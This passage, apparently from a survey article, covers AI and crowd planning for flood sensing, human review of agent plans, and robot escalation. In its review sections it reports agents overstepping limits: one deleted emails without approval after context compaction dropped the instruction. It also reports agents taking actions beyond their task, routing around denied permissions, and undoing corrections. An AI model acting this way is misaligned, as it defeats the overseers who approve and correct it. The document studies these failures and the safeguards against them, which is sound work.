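Han and colleagues also gave each participant a 1% to 5% chance of dropping out without warning, with no distinction between a pilot who leaves and a drone that breaks down. Completion fell on every dataset, most sharply from 84% to 76% on one built from bicycle trips.

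Several language models asked to write the schedule directly produced inconsistent plans with obvious errors. Current models may well do better. The only outdoor test used one drone, which photographed three sights in a Xi'an park within 35 minutes, with a battery change on the way. The test confirms that a drone can carry out such a schedule but provides very little evidence about coordinating a crowd.

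Because pilot and drone must meet, every drone that flies to a damaged building brings a person along, even though a city might buy drones to keep people away from danger. The model includes that person's position, speed and hours of availability but no measure of danger, so it treats a leaning wall and an open square the same if they take equally long to reach.

### Preferences and fair shares

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on AgentSense, criticise it for relying on idealised assumptions about workers. Their paper, *Language-Grounded Multi-Agent Planning for Personalized and Fair Participatory Urban Sensing*, presents a successor called MAPUS. It gives each participant an agent with a profile of that person's habits, finances and preferred surroundings. The agent decides whether to accept a job and proposes a route.

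MAPUS adds a satisfaction score to the coverage formula. The score measures how well the surroundings along the route, such as parks, shops or factories, match the participant's preferences, minus a penalty for risks such as crime. A coordinator agent then chooses among the volunteers by combining the coverage each person would add with a fairness score of 1/(1 + h), where h is the number of times the system has picked them before. The fairness score falls from 1 for someone new to 0.2 for someone picked four times. The coordinator rescales coverage and fairness before combining them, and a weight β sets the balance between them.

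A round of negotiation follows, in which the coordinator finds the two routes that overlap most and proposes changes. The changes take effect only if both participants' agents accept. In the medium Beijing setting, negotiation reduced the average overlap from 3.5% to 1.3% and raised coverage from 4.98 to 5.12. Satisfaction fell slightly, from 0.880 to 0.875.

On the largest Beijing task, MAPUS scored 5.25 for coverage and 0.90 for satisfaction, compared with 5.21 and 0.63 for Ji and colleagues' older planner. On the smallest task, the older planner had better coverage. The satisfaction comparison favors MAPUS because only MAPUS was designed to score highly on satisfaction. A single language model given the same profiles is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.69 for satisfaction.

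Guo and colleagues also tested the same 30 workers over 60 jobs, with up to 20 places on each job. When the coordinator selected workers only for coverage, it repeatedly used a small group and rarely used the rest, which gave the best coverage and the lowest satisfaction. Always choosing the people with the fewest past jobs shared the work most evenly but gave the worst coverage. The combined rule came close to the best coverage and shared the work much more evenly.

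An even distribution of jobs is not necessarily fair. The fairness score only counts jobs, so it treats two trips to a flooded street and two trips to a dry one as equal shares. It also does not account for whether being picked is a benefit or a burden. If a small group gets most of the jobs, everyone else loses income when the jobs pay well, but the group carries most of the burden when the jobs are unpleasant.

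When two candidates have nearly the same score, MAPUS has a language model choose between them based on their profiles, including their economic situation. The model might give the job to whoever needs the money most, so in a flood it could send the poorest residents into the water.

### Workers made of GPS records

Most of the "workers" in these experiments are based on records of past journeys. AgentSense and MAPUS use taxi and ride-hailing data, and HoCs-MPQ uses similar data plus bicycle trips. Ji and colleagues had real students, but they tested their planner afterwards on the students' recorded movements, and no student received an assignment from it.

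*AG-MPBS* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a planner for drones and ground vehicles, partly on the grounds that human participants accept tasks voluntarily and behave unpredictably, whereas machines are easier to control. Yet in its test, 300 simulated machines move according to the GPS records of 182 people. This shows how little a GPS record reveals about the person who made it. The same record can represent a person or a drone because a simulated participant that follows it cannot refuse, tire or object.

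These records are reasonable evidence about computing time and how much ground a group could cover, but weak evidence that people would do the work. AgentSense includes absent workers, but the researchers decide who is absent. In the first HAC-ER trials, real responders accepted fewer than half of their assignments. A planner that works well when a few workers are missing could do badly if people declined half its requests.

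The participants in MAPUS can at least refuse, but language models simulate them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated the profiles and that real ones could require sensitive personal data. An agent's consent is therefore a guess about what a person would accept. In a real deployment, a resident's agent might agree to a detour before the resident knew about it.

*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) simulates supervisors who control robots from a station and whose fatigue can make an earlier assignment unsuitable. AgentSense, HoCs-MPQ and MAPUS have no comparable measure of fatigue for people who carry out sensing tasks on foot.

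### Who gets the flooded street

A deployer could make the planner account for danger by adding a penalty for risk. MAPUS applies such a penalty to routes, and the general formula in Han, Quan and colleagues' survey has separate weights for risk and loss of privacy, alongside time, energy and quality of service.

In the flood survey, even a tiny penalty for sending a person to the harbour would break the tie in favour of the robot. But if the robot had broken down after taking its market readings, the best alternative to sending a resident to the harbour would be to spend the last payment on a second photograph from the hillside. That gives a J of 2.08, compared with 2.25 for the harbour, so with any penalty below about 0.17 the planner would still send a resident into fast-moving water.

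With a weighted penalty, the planner will therefore still send people into danger if the expected benefit is large enough. A fixed rule against sending people into moving water would prevent this regardless of the benefit. Ramos Silva and Burke's server already uses fixed rules to protect drones. For physical danger, a fixed rule seems clearly better, and weights can handle milder matters such as a dull route.

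The choice of α similarly affects how far participants travel. When Ji and colleagues set it to 1, their planner spread participants over as much of the region as possible, especially those with plenty of slack time. Someone paid by the hour may welcome the longer trip, but in an unpaid survey, the people who reported the most free time would give up the most of it.

Pay depends on how the planner treats costs. Ji and colleagues pay everyone the same hourly rate, and workers in AgentSense's tests earn one unit per time step, so neither group gets extra money for going somewhere dangerous or unpleasant. If workers could name their own price, a planner with a tight budget would tend to choose those who asked for the least. The evaluator's advice to replace worker 2 with the cheaper worker 5 follows the same logic. HoCs-MPQ has no budget, so whoever runs it decides what to pay.

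The deployer or requester makes these choices before the first message goes out, subject to any legal limits on automated assignment. A resident can refuse a street but has no say over α, β or the price of risk. If the emergency office approves plans by looking at a coverage map, it may not notice the effects of these settings, because the map is the same whether the robot or the resident goes to the harbour.

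## How people check a plan before it is carried out

Suppose the flood planner proposes sending a drone, two robots and 40 residents to particular streets, and an emergency officer has one minute to accept, change or reject the plan. Whether this review protects anyone depends on what the officer sees and how the planner responds to the officer's decision.

### What the reviewer sees

Some agents ask for approval of each step. Others, such as the coding agent Devin, ask once for the whole plan, which means fewer interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a general trade-off between fatigue and security in these choices, and finds that people who see only "Allow this action?" more or less have to guess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain summary of the action, how easily someone could undo it, and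 the agent's reasons. The agent should wait if nobody answers, and the screen should make this clear.

Even when a step is described clearly, a person who checks it on its own can miss a problem created by an earlier step. Suppose the office has told the planner to keep residents off the river path. The planner asks to send a volunteer to a street sign near the footbridge, and the sign is on the list of approved places. But an earlier step in the plan closed the only other road to the sign, so the volunteer will have to take the river path.

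Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied failures in which each step is allowed but the steps together do something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

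| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display quoted the user's restriction and summarized the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one statement, with links to the supporting records. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

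For the flood office, a useful screen would state that the volunteer must walk along the river path.

### Which steps need consent

An officer who had to approve every drone turn would soon stop reading the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Those categories suit office work, but a flood survey would also need one for actions that could endanger a worker. The survey's rules might look like this:

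| Proposed step | Main concern | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drone photographs an empty main road | Little | Goes ahead without a prompt |
| Robot enters a street where it may get stuck | Cost | Office decides |
| Drone films back gardens | Privacy | Office decides and limits storage |
| Agent sends a warning to 5,000 phones | Nobody can recall it | Office approves the exact text |
| Resident photographs a sign from dry ground | Some danger | Resident decides after seeing the route |
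| Resident enters moving water | Serious danger | Fixed rule forbids it |

The office can agree to spend its own money, but it can't accept a danger on a resident's behalf. The law may also require human oversight of some of these steps.

People who write rules in advance still have many actions to check, and they do not necessarily check them more strictly. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, and blocked only 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and an "ask" rule blocks an action only if the person refuses it when prompted. This group saw an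 average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later.

### What becomes of a correction

A reviewer often wants to change a plan instead of rejecting it. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, people could add, delete or rewrite a step, or split a step that contained two actions. During execution, they could also send the agent feedback or specify an action themselves. After such a change, the planner should recalculate travel times, cost and coverage, then return the new plan for approval, because changing the plan for one street can move someone assigned to another. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action the person reviewed, so a later change needs a new check.

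Suppose the officer deletes a resident's visit to Quay Street because nobody should go there. The edit removes only that visit, so the planner finds a gap in its coverage and assigns another resident to fill it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for another route when someone denies them permission. This is helpful when a road is blocked, but dangerous when the officer doesn't want anyone to reach the destination.

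The officer could instead type "keep people away from the quay". *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this may fail. The sentence is ambiguous, since it doesn't define where the quay ends, how long the ban lasts or whether it covers drone pilots. The language model may also give the sentence less weight as new reports arrive. The model receives its instructions, the sensor reports and its own earlier work as one long text, called its context, in which the officer's sentence has no special status.

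An agent can also lose the instruction to wait for approval. When an agent's context nears its maximum length, many systems replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction once after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

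In their larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that 91% of constraints survived one round of compaction, but only 46% survived three. How much survives evidently depends on the model, the summary prompt and the length of the text. A flood survey that produces hundreds of sensor reports could go through several rounds of compaction in an afternoon.

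Even a correction that has taken effect may not last. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted agents just after an error and gave some of them guidance on repairing it. In one set of tasks, open-weight models with this guidance corrected the error in 57 runs and later undid the correction in 10 of them.

### Overrides that stay in force

To fix this, Tran and colleagues replace the typed sentence with a form. An *override* is a human instruction that replaces one of the planner's decisions. They use three types, each of which stays in effect for a different length of time.

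A *constraint* adds a limit missing from the planner's information, such as a robot's failing battery or a closed street. The planner must never break a hard constraint, and may break a soft one only if no other assignment is possible. A *priority* makes one task, or all tasks of a kind, more urgent until the work is complete. A *strategy* sets how the team coordinates, for example by keeping robots in separate districts, and lasts for the whole mission or a set number of planning rounds.

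To enter an override, the operator fills in fields for its type, the robot or task concerned and its scope. A server checks the form and returns it to the operator if something is missing, so the planner never receives an incomplete instruction. The server stores valid overrides outside the conversation, and software puts all active ones at the start of the planner's input each time it runs. If two conflict, constraints outrank priorities, which outrank strategies, and a newer override replaces an older one of the same type for the same robot or task. The planner can read the overrides but can't add, change or delete them.

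Tran and colleagues first say that a constraint lasts until the operator lifts it, but their procedure also removes it when the job it applies to is complete. Under that second rule, a ban on sending people to Quay Street could lapse as soon as a robot had taken one reading there.

Tests of the method covered nine language models in eight simulated robot scenarios, with five runs per model and condition. Success rose in 18 of the 71 usable comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. The average success rate rose from about 81% to 85%, but practically all of this gain came from GPT-OSS-20B.

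The overrides worked best in the scenario most like a forbidden street, in which an urgent job lay inside a sealed room. Four models completed none of their tasks there without an override. With one, three of them completed 75% and the fourth completed 50%. The other five models completed 75% either way. But when an urgent task appeared midway through the job, overrides cut one model's success from 80% to zero. In a scenario with a narrow corridor, another model used up its output limit before it assigned anything.

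These tests don't show whether a form works better than a sentence for correcting a plan, because the comparison runs had no human corrections. The overrides were also in place before the first planning round, so the tests provide little evidence about corrections made halfway through. The compaction experiments offer better support for the claim, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues preserved over 90% of instructions by storing them separately from the summary.

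A stored constraint is also only text, so it works only if the model follows it. A program that rejects any plan placing a person on Quay Street would be a firmer safeguard, as the fixed rules on the drone server are.

### How often plans break stated constraints

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models adapt their plans as constraints are revealed one at a time. The benchmark has 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has hidden constraints concerning the world, such as having no iron at home, and the user, such as a worry about tools that get very hot. When a plan breaks a constraint, the benchmark reveals it and the model tries again. To succeed, the final plan must respect all the constraints and be feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. Other language models judge the plans, and their scores agreed well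 with those of human judges.

The best of ten models, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks. On average, the ten models broke already known constraints about 0.8 times per task, and GPT-5 did so about 0.4 times. Nearly 18% of attempts ended early because the model kept breaking known constraints without discovering new ones. The test is demanding, with about 41 constraints per task. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best current agents probably do better.

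Liu and colleagues also repeated every known constraint to the model at each turn, much as stored overrides do. The share of attempts that ended in a plan within the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but overall success rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Some of the new plans apparently followed the rules but didn't accomplish the task. For example, the flood office might get a plan that keeps everyone off Quay Street but includes no way to measure the water there. A rule-checking program would pass this plan, so someone still has to judge whether it makes sense.

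### How many faults reviewers catch

People are not especially good at judging plans. They tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it, which is called *automation bias*. They can also become less careful when they have to answer too many requests, which is called *approval fatigue*.

In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who could see the plans but not edit them, only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed plan. People who could edit improved one flawed plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point scale, but made all three correct plans worse, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long outdated, but the result is mainly about how people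 review plans.

Explanations of an agent's work help people check it less than designers hope. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that lets people edit its plan and asks before doing anything irreversible. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In *When Should Users Check?*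 (2025), participants overlooked early mistakes because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

Making reviewers answer a question before they decide may help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Reviewers had to identify an assumption behind a step, consider what would happen if a key step changed, do both, or do neither. Those who only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who only considered changes accepted the most. Only the gap between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither question was clearly better than none. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving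 accurate feedback than the group with no question. Asking "What does this plan assume about the footbridge?" seems sensible for the flood officer, but the evidence that it helps is thin.

Time pressure probably makes people's checks less reliable. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, people relied more on AI suggestions when they were short of time. Repetition has a similar effect. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some people had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

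Trained reviewers may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced flood officer is more like the experts, though perhaps less so at the end of a 12-hour shift.

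### What a second check adds

Suppose the planner produces 200 plans a day and 5% of them, or 10, are faulty. An alert reviewer who catches 60% of the faulty plans lets 4 through. If the same reviewer is tired by evening and catches only 30%, 7 out of every 10 faulty plans would get through.

A second check helps most when it is independent, meaning that it is just as likely to catch a fault the first check missed as any other. If the two checks have catch rates a and b, then out of 10 faults, an average of 10 × (1 − a) × (1 − b) get through both. Two alert reviewers who each catch 60% of faults would let through 10 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 1.6.

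But suppose both reviewers use a map that still shows a footbridge that has collapsed, and three of the ten faults involve that bridge. Neither reviewer can catch those three. Each still catches six faults, all from the other seven. Together they miss an average of about 3.14 faults, including all three that involve the bridge.

| Check | Faulty plans that get through |
|---|---|
| One alert reviewer | 4 |
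| One tired reviewer | 7 |
| Two alert reviewers, independent | 1.6 |
| Tired reviewer and an independent check that catches 60% | 2.8 |
| Two alert reviewers with the same outdated map | About 3.1 |

With the shared map, the second reviewer prevents less than one fault a day instead of 2.4. Two copies of the same language model might also share blind spots. A program that compares each route with the latest road closures would be a better second check, even if it caught fewer faults overall, because it uses information the officer doesn't have.

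Extra checks also stop good plans. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 190 sound plans, one reviewer holds up 19 a day. Two independent reviewers, either of whom can block a plan, hold up about 36. Checking 200 plans would also take one person almost two hours, at the 33 seconds per plan that reviewers typically took with Hossain and colleagues' best display.

The 60% figure may be optimistic. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. An officer who sees 19 sound plans for every faulty one will get used to approving plans.

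### The worker as a reviewer

The resident who receives the task can check it with information that nobody at headquarters has. Tran and colleagues point out that their planner uses only the data it receives and has no access to radio alerts or to what an operator can see directly. A resident standing in the street may notice that the footbridge is gone or that water is lifting a manhole cover. In the example above, if residents turn back from two of the three bridge tasks, the number of harmful faults falls from about 3.1 to 1.1.

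This check comes late, when the resident is already close to the water, and it misses dangers that can't be seen from the street, such as a barrier upstream that is about to open. The office therefore can't treat a resident's acceptance as proof that a task is safe.

The check works when residents see the route and the known hazards before they accept, and can turn back at any point without a penalty. The planner also needs their reason for turning back. If a resident can press "unsafe" and the software treats this as a hard constraint, all tasks at that spot stop until an operator investigates. Robots can similarly check whether a task is feasible, but without the financial pressure to accept it that residents may feel.

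Suppose a photograph pays $15 and a refusal pays nothing. A resident who needs the money then has a reason to step into the water instead of reporting the hazard. Residents face similar pressure if the software offers fewer jobs to people who refuse them. Under such terms, a lack of refusals is very weak evidence that the tasks are safe, because the people who most need the work are the least able to refuse it. Players in the HAC-ER trials did turn down tasks, but their livelihoods didn't depend on accepting them.

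A deployer can remove most of this pressure by paying for the trip whether or not the resident completes the task, and by leaving safety refusals out of any rating. Some people might then invent hazards to get paid without doing the task, so the deployer could ask for a photograph of the hazard, taken from a safe distance. The photograph would often also show how high the water has risen.

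## How robots refuse tasks, report trouble and call for a person

Robots can turn down assignments too, if their software recognises that they can't do the job. If something goes wrong after they set off, they can report it and ask for help. *Escalation* means passing such a problem from a robot or an agent to a person while the work is under way. It fails if no machine detects the problem or if the person who should answer is busy with another robot.

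### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose the flood office has a small rover, a larger rover and a robot dog, and wants to know how deep the water is in an underpass. It coordinates the robots with the software from *HMCF*. A central language model, the assistant agent, first loads a profile of each robot, listing its type, battery level and the kinds of ground it can cross. The office can also add the robots' manuals. Someone at the office then types the request into a group chat, and the assistant agent assigns the task to the small rover.

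The small rover's own agent compares the task with its information about the rover. If the kerb is too high, this agent refuses the task, and the assistant agent has to find another robot. If the agent accepts and the rover gets stuck halfway, it sends an error message. The assistant agent then requests every robot's position, battery level and progress, and redistributes the work. Each robot's agent checks its new task before the robot moves.

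A person can step in through three channels. A broadcast goes to every robot. A group message can tag one robot so that only that robot responds, but all the agents see the message and the assistant agent allows for it in later assignments. A private message reaches only one robot, so if the operator privately orders the larger rover to stay out of the flooded underpass, the assistant agent doesn't learn of the order and may send the robot dog there.

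All these orders are chat messages, without the fixed fields of a typed override. When the assistant agent reassigns work, it relies on a summary of the chat instead of the full text, so an order could be lost the same way the instructions were in the email experiments.

### What a robot's refusal is worth

The HMCF team tested the software in a simulator on 50 tasks set in a house, a store, a restaurant, an office and a garden. Each task needed at least three robots of different kinds, and the team ran each task ten times. The team then removed the person, and after that removed the robots' own checks.

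| Version | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| No person | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| No person and no checks by the robots' agents | 76.6% | 24.2 |

The robots' checks added 11.6 percentage points and the person added 4.2. The person could answer "yes" or "no" once, when a robot's agent and the assistant agent disagreed. The 4.2 points are close to a best case because the person was a robotics expert and every answer was correct. Without the person, HMCF did about as well as the best older planner in the comparison, which completed 88.0%.

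In a laboratory trial, three real robots searched for apples. The small rover met an obstacle it couldn't get past, so the assistant agent reassigned the rover's search area to the larger one. When none of the robots could reach the apples, the system asked the supervisor for help.

HMCF assumes that the robots stay connected throughout. In a flood, the network may be among the first things to fail, and people in the office will have trouble telling a rover that can't send its error message from one that is still working.

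### When the planner turns to a person

HMCF's robots mainly report their own difficulties. In CoMuRoS, the system from *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, robots also watch for events that affect their teammates. A language model identifies which events are relevant, and only those reach the central planner, which then revises the plan.

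In one experiment, a researcher knocked a green object off the back of a robot dog, and another robot detected the fall. The planner ordered the dog to sit, because the only robot with an arm couldn't reach the back of a standing dog. The arm put the object back, and both robots returned to their original jobs. This worked in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the planner put the steps in the wrong order. In a separate test, a robot correctly ignored a red object that someone threw in front of it. This filtering means the planner receives far fewer messages, but if a robot wrongly classes an event as irrelevant, it doesn't report the event to anyone who could correct the mistake.

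Another experiment used a robot arm that pushed a ball off a table into a box, which three small robots carried away. The researchers moved the table slightly so that the ball missed. The arm's camera detected the miss. The planner found no robot that could pick up the ball, so it assigned the job to the user. In all five trials, the user put the ball in the box and the robots continued the task.

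The person who set the goal thus became a worker for the planner. That is harmless when the job is picking up a ball. In a flood, though, robots often can't do a job because the place is dangerous, so their inability to do it would be a poor reason to send a resident. CoMuRoS has no rule for this case. Its planner also aims to finish every task after a failure, and the researchers leave for future work the question of when a partial result would be better.

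### A gate outside the language model

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, let a language model propose plans for a crew of robots but give it no means of moving them. Every step goes to a conventional program, the Robot Orchestrator, which runs five checks just before the robot acts:

- The robot has the skill that the step names.
- The details are valid and match what the user asked for.
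- The step comes next in an approved sequence.
- The robot is in the right state, for example loaded before it departs.
- Any value that the step depends on has arrived and makes sense.

If the original plan fails its checks, the planner gets one chance to revise it. If a step fails during the work, the Orchestrator halts the mission and reports the failure.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated missions in which a drone looked for a victim and a ground robot drove to the spot. They planted faults in eight of the missions. When the language model had all the rules in its prompt but no program enforced them, 23% of the steps it sent to the robots were faulty. It sent the faulty step in all eight missions with planted faults, and six of those steps set a robot moving. With the Orchestrator in place, no faulty step reached the robots. A second test, using software stand-ins for a humanoid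 robot and a robot dog, ran identical plans with and without the Orchestrator. Faulty steps fell from 9 of 35 without it to none with it.

More information made some of the planner's errors harder to spot. When a user asked the robots to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad that wasn't on their map, the planner invented a skill if it had the least information, but chose a different destination that did exist if it had the most. The Orchestrator caught the substitution because it compares each destination with the request. A flood planner making the same error might measure an open street when asked about a closed one.

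The planning model, GPT-5.4 mini, is small, and a stronger one might propose fewer bad steps. The gate enforces only written rules, so it will let a robot drive into fast water if nobody has listed that as a hazard. Liu and colleagues ran only two trials with real robots, so most of the evidence comes from simulation.

The three designs differ most in how much they leave to a language model.

| | HMCF | CoMuRoS | Physical Agentic AI |
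|---|---|---|---|
| Check before motion | Each robot's language model judges whether it can do the task | Central language model compares the task with the robots' listed abilities | Conventional program runs five checks on each step |
| Confirmation of success | Robots report status and progress | Cameras and a vision model in the ball trials; other functions can report completion without a sensor | Each skill returns a report when it ends |
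| Safety functions outside the language model | Motion controllers and a fixed set of commands | Motion controllers and a fixed set of functions | Motion controllers and the Orchestrator |
| Response to failure | Reassigns the task | Revises the plan, and may use a person | Halts and reports |

For a flood survey, the Orchestrator's checks are the strongest protection against a bad order, but one stuck rover shouldn't end the survey of a whole city. An office could combine the designs by letting a language model reassign work after a failure and putting each new step through the Orchestrator's checks.

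### Checking that the work is done

A robot's own report is weak evidence that it has finished a job. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot a verification agent that compares photographs taken before and after every step. If the agent finds a failure, the robot tries to correct it alone. If the robot can't, for instance because the object is out of reach, the planner looks for another robot. If no recovery is possible, the program exits.

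The researchers tested this with real robot arms and deliberately moved objects during the work. The verification agents detected 90% to 100% of the failures, and the revised plans were sound in every case, but the robots completed only 40% to 80% of tasks, depending on the type. They lacked the skill to repair some damage, such as a collapsed stack of blocks. An operator will therefore often get an accurate alarm when it is too late for an easy fix.

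Before-and-after photographs also wouldn't reveal that a rover had gone to the wrong street sign.

### How many robots one operator can watch

Most of these experiments involved a handful of robots. Li, An and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, compared 12 representative systems and found that physical tests typically used two to eight robots. None of the surveyed studies with human intervention measured how people's mental load grows with the size of the team. The best guide to that is older research on *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can run at once.

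Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably well without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long each intervention takes, including the time the operator needs to understand the problem. After attending to one robot, the operator has NT minutes before it needs help again. In that time the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so

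fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each robot can work alone for 9 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of a person's attention (its interaction time), one person can run 10 robots. If each needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can run 4.

The formula counts the robot that the operator is currently helping. If that robot has to stand still while it gets help, only 9 of the 10 robots, or 3 of the 4, are working at any moment. A robot can also have a high neglect time because it is slow. A slow rover takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so it needs attention less often, but it also surveys fewer streets.

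Both quantities are hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they made progress. The results were consistently too high because operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A manufacturer's figure from tests without operators could mislead a flood office in the same way.

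Interaction time grows with the team. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two parts take longer when there are more robots. If having ten robots raises the interaction time from 1 minute to 1.5, the formula gives only 7 robots.

The usual measures also treat robots as independent, an assumption Crandall and Cummings (2007) state in their work. But in the flood survey, a ground robot may be waiting for a drone to find a dry route, so if the drone's alarm goes unanswered, both machines can stop. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that their new model is more accurate than models based on neglect time.

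### Queues and simultaneous alarms

The formula works best if robots take turns asking for help at regular times. Real robots ask at irregular times, so some wait while a person helps others. Standard queueing theory can estimate the effect of this waiting. The figures below assume that neglect time and interaction time vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, and that one robot's trouble doesn't cause another's.

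| | IT of 1 minute | IT of 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Robots according to the formula | 10 | 4 |
| Robots working, if they ask in turn | 9 | 3 |
| Robots working, if they ask at random | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Average wait before the operator starts to help | 2.0 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Largest team with an average wait under 1 minute | 7 | 2 |

An office that wants quick responses therefore has to give each operator fewer robots than the formula suggests. The operator will then have idle time, which might look wasteful to whoever sets the budget but keeps the wait short.

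Robots wait longer for help when a shared failure stops them all. If the mobile network drops and all ten robots need help at once, an operator who spends 1 minute on each will reach the last one after 9 minutes. At 3 minutes each, the last robot would wait 27 minutes. To reach every robot within 2 minutes of a shared failure, the operator could have at most three robots if each takes 1 minute, or one if each takes 3.

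### Forty-three cars for each person

Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or about 43 cars per person. The ratio for cars on the road would be lower, since the fleet figure presumably includes cars that are parked or charging.

This is far above 4 or 10, mainly because the staff do a different job. Waymo told a US senator that its staff in this role have never driven its cars remotely on public roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They give advice when a car needs it, but the car drives itself. By the formula, a fan-out of 43 needs a neglect time of 42 minutes if each intervention takes one minute, or just over two hours if each takes three.

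Waymo's figures also imply that the average ride used at most about 1.8 minutes of staff time, and probably much less. Seventy people were on duty at all times, which comes to about 706,000 minutes of staff time a week, and the cars provided over 400,000 rides a week.

Pooling staff also shortens waits, if any free person can answer any robot's call. In the earlier example, a robot would wait 2.0 minutes on average if two operators had ten robots each. If they shared all 20, the average wait would fall to about 1.4 minutes. The drawback is that the person who answers may know nothing about that robot's earlier problems.

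Waymo's ratio doesn't show how often cars request help or how long they wait for it. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often interventions occur and how long the connection delay is, among other things. The following month, it criticised the industry's lack of transparency and described a "patchwork of safety practices". A flood office shouldn't copy Waymo's ratio without those figures, because its robots would work in unfamiliar conditions and would probably need help much more often than a car on streets it drives every day.

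### Problems that no agent takes on

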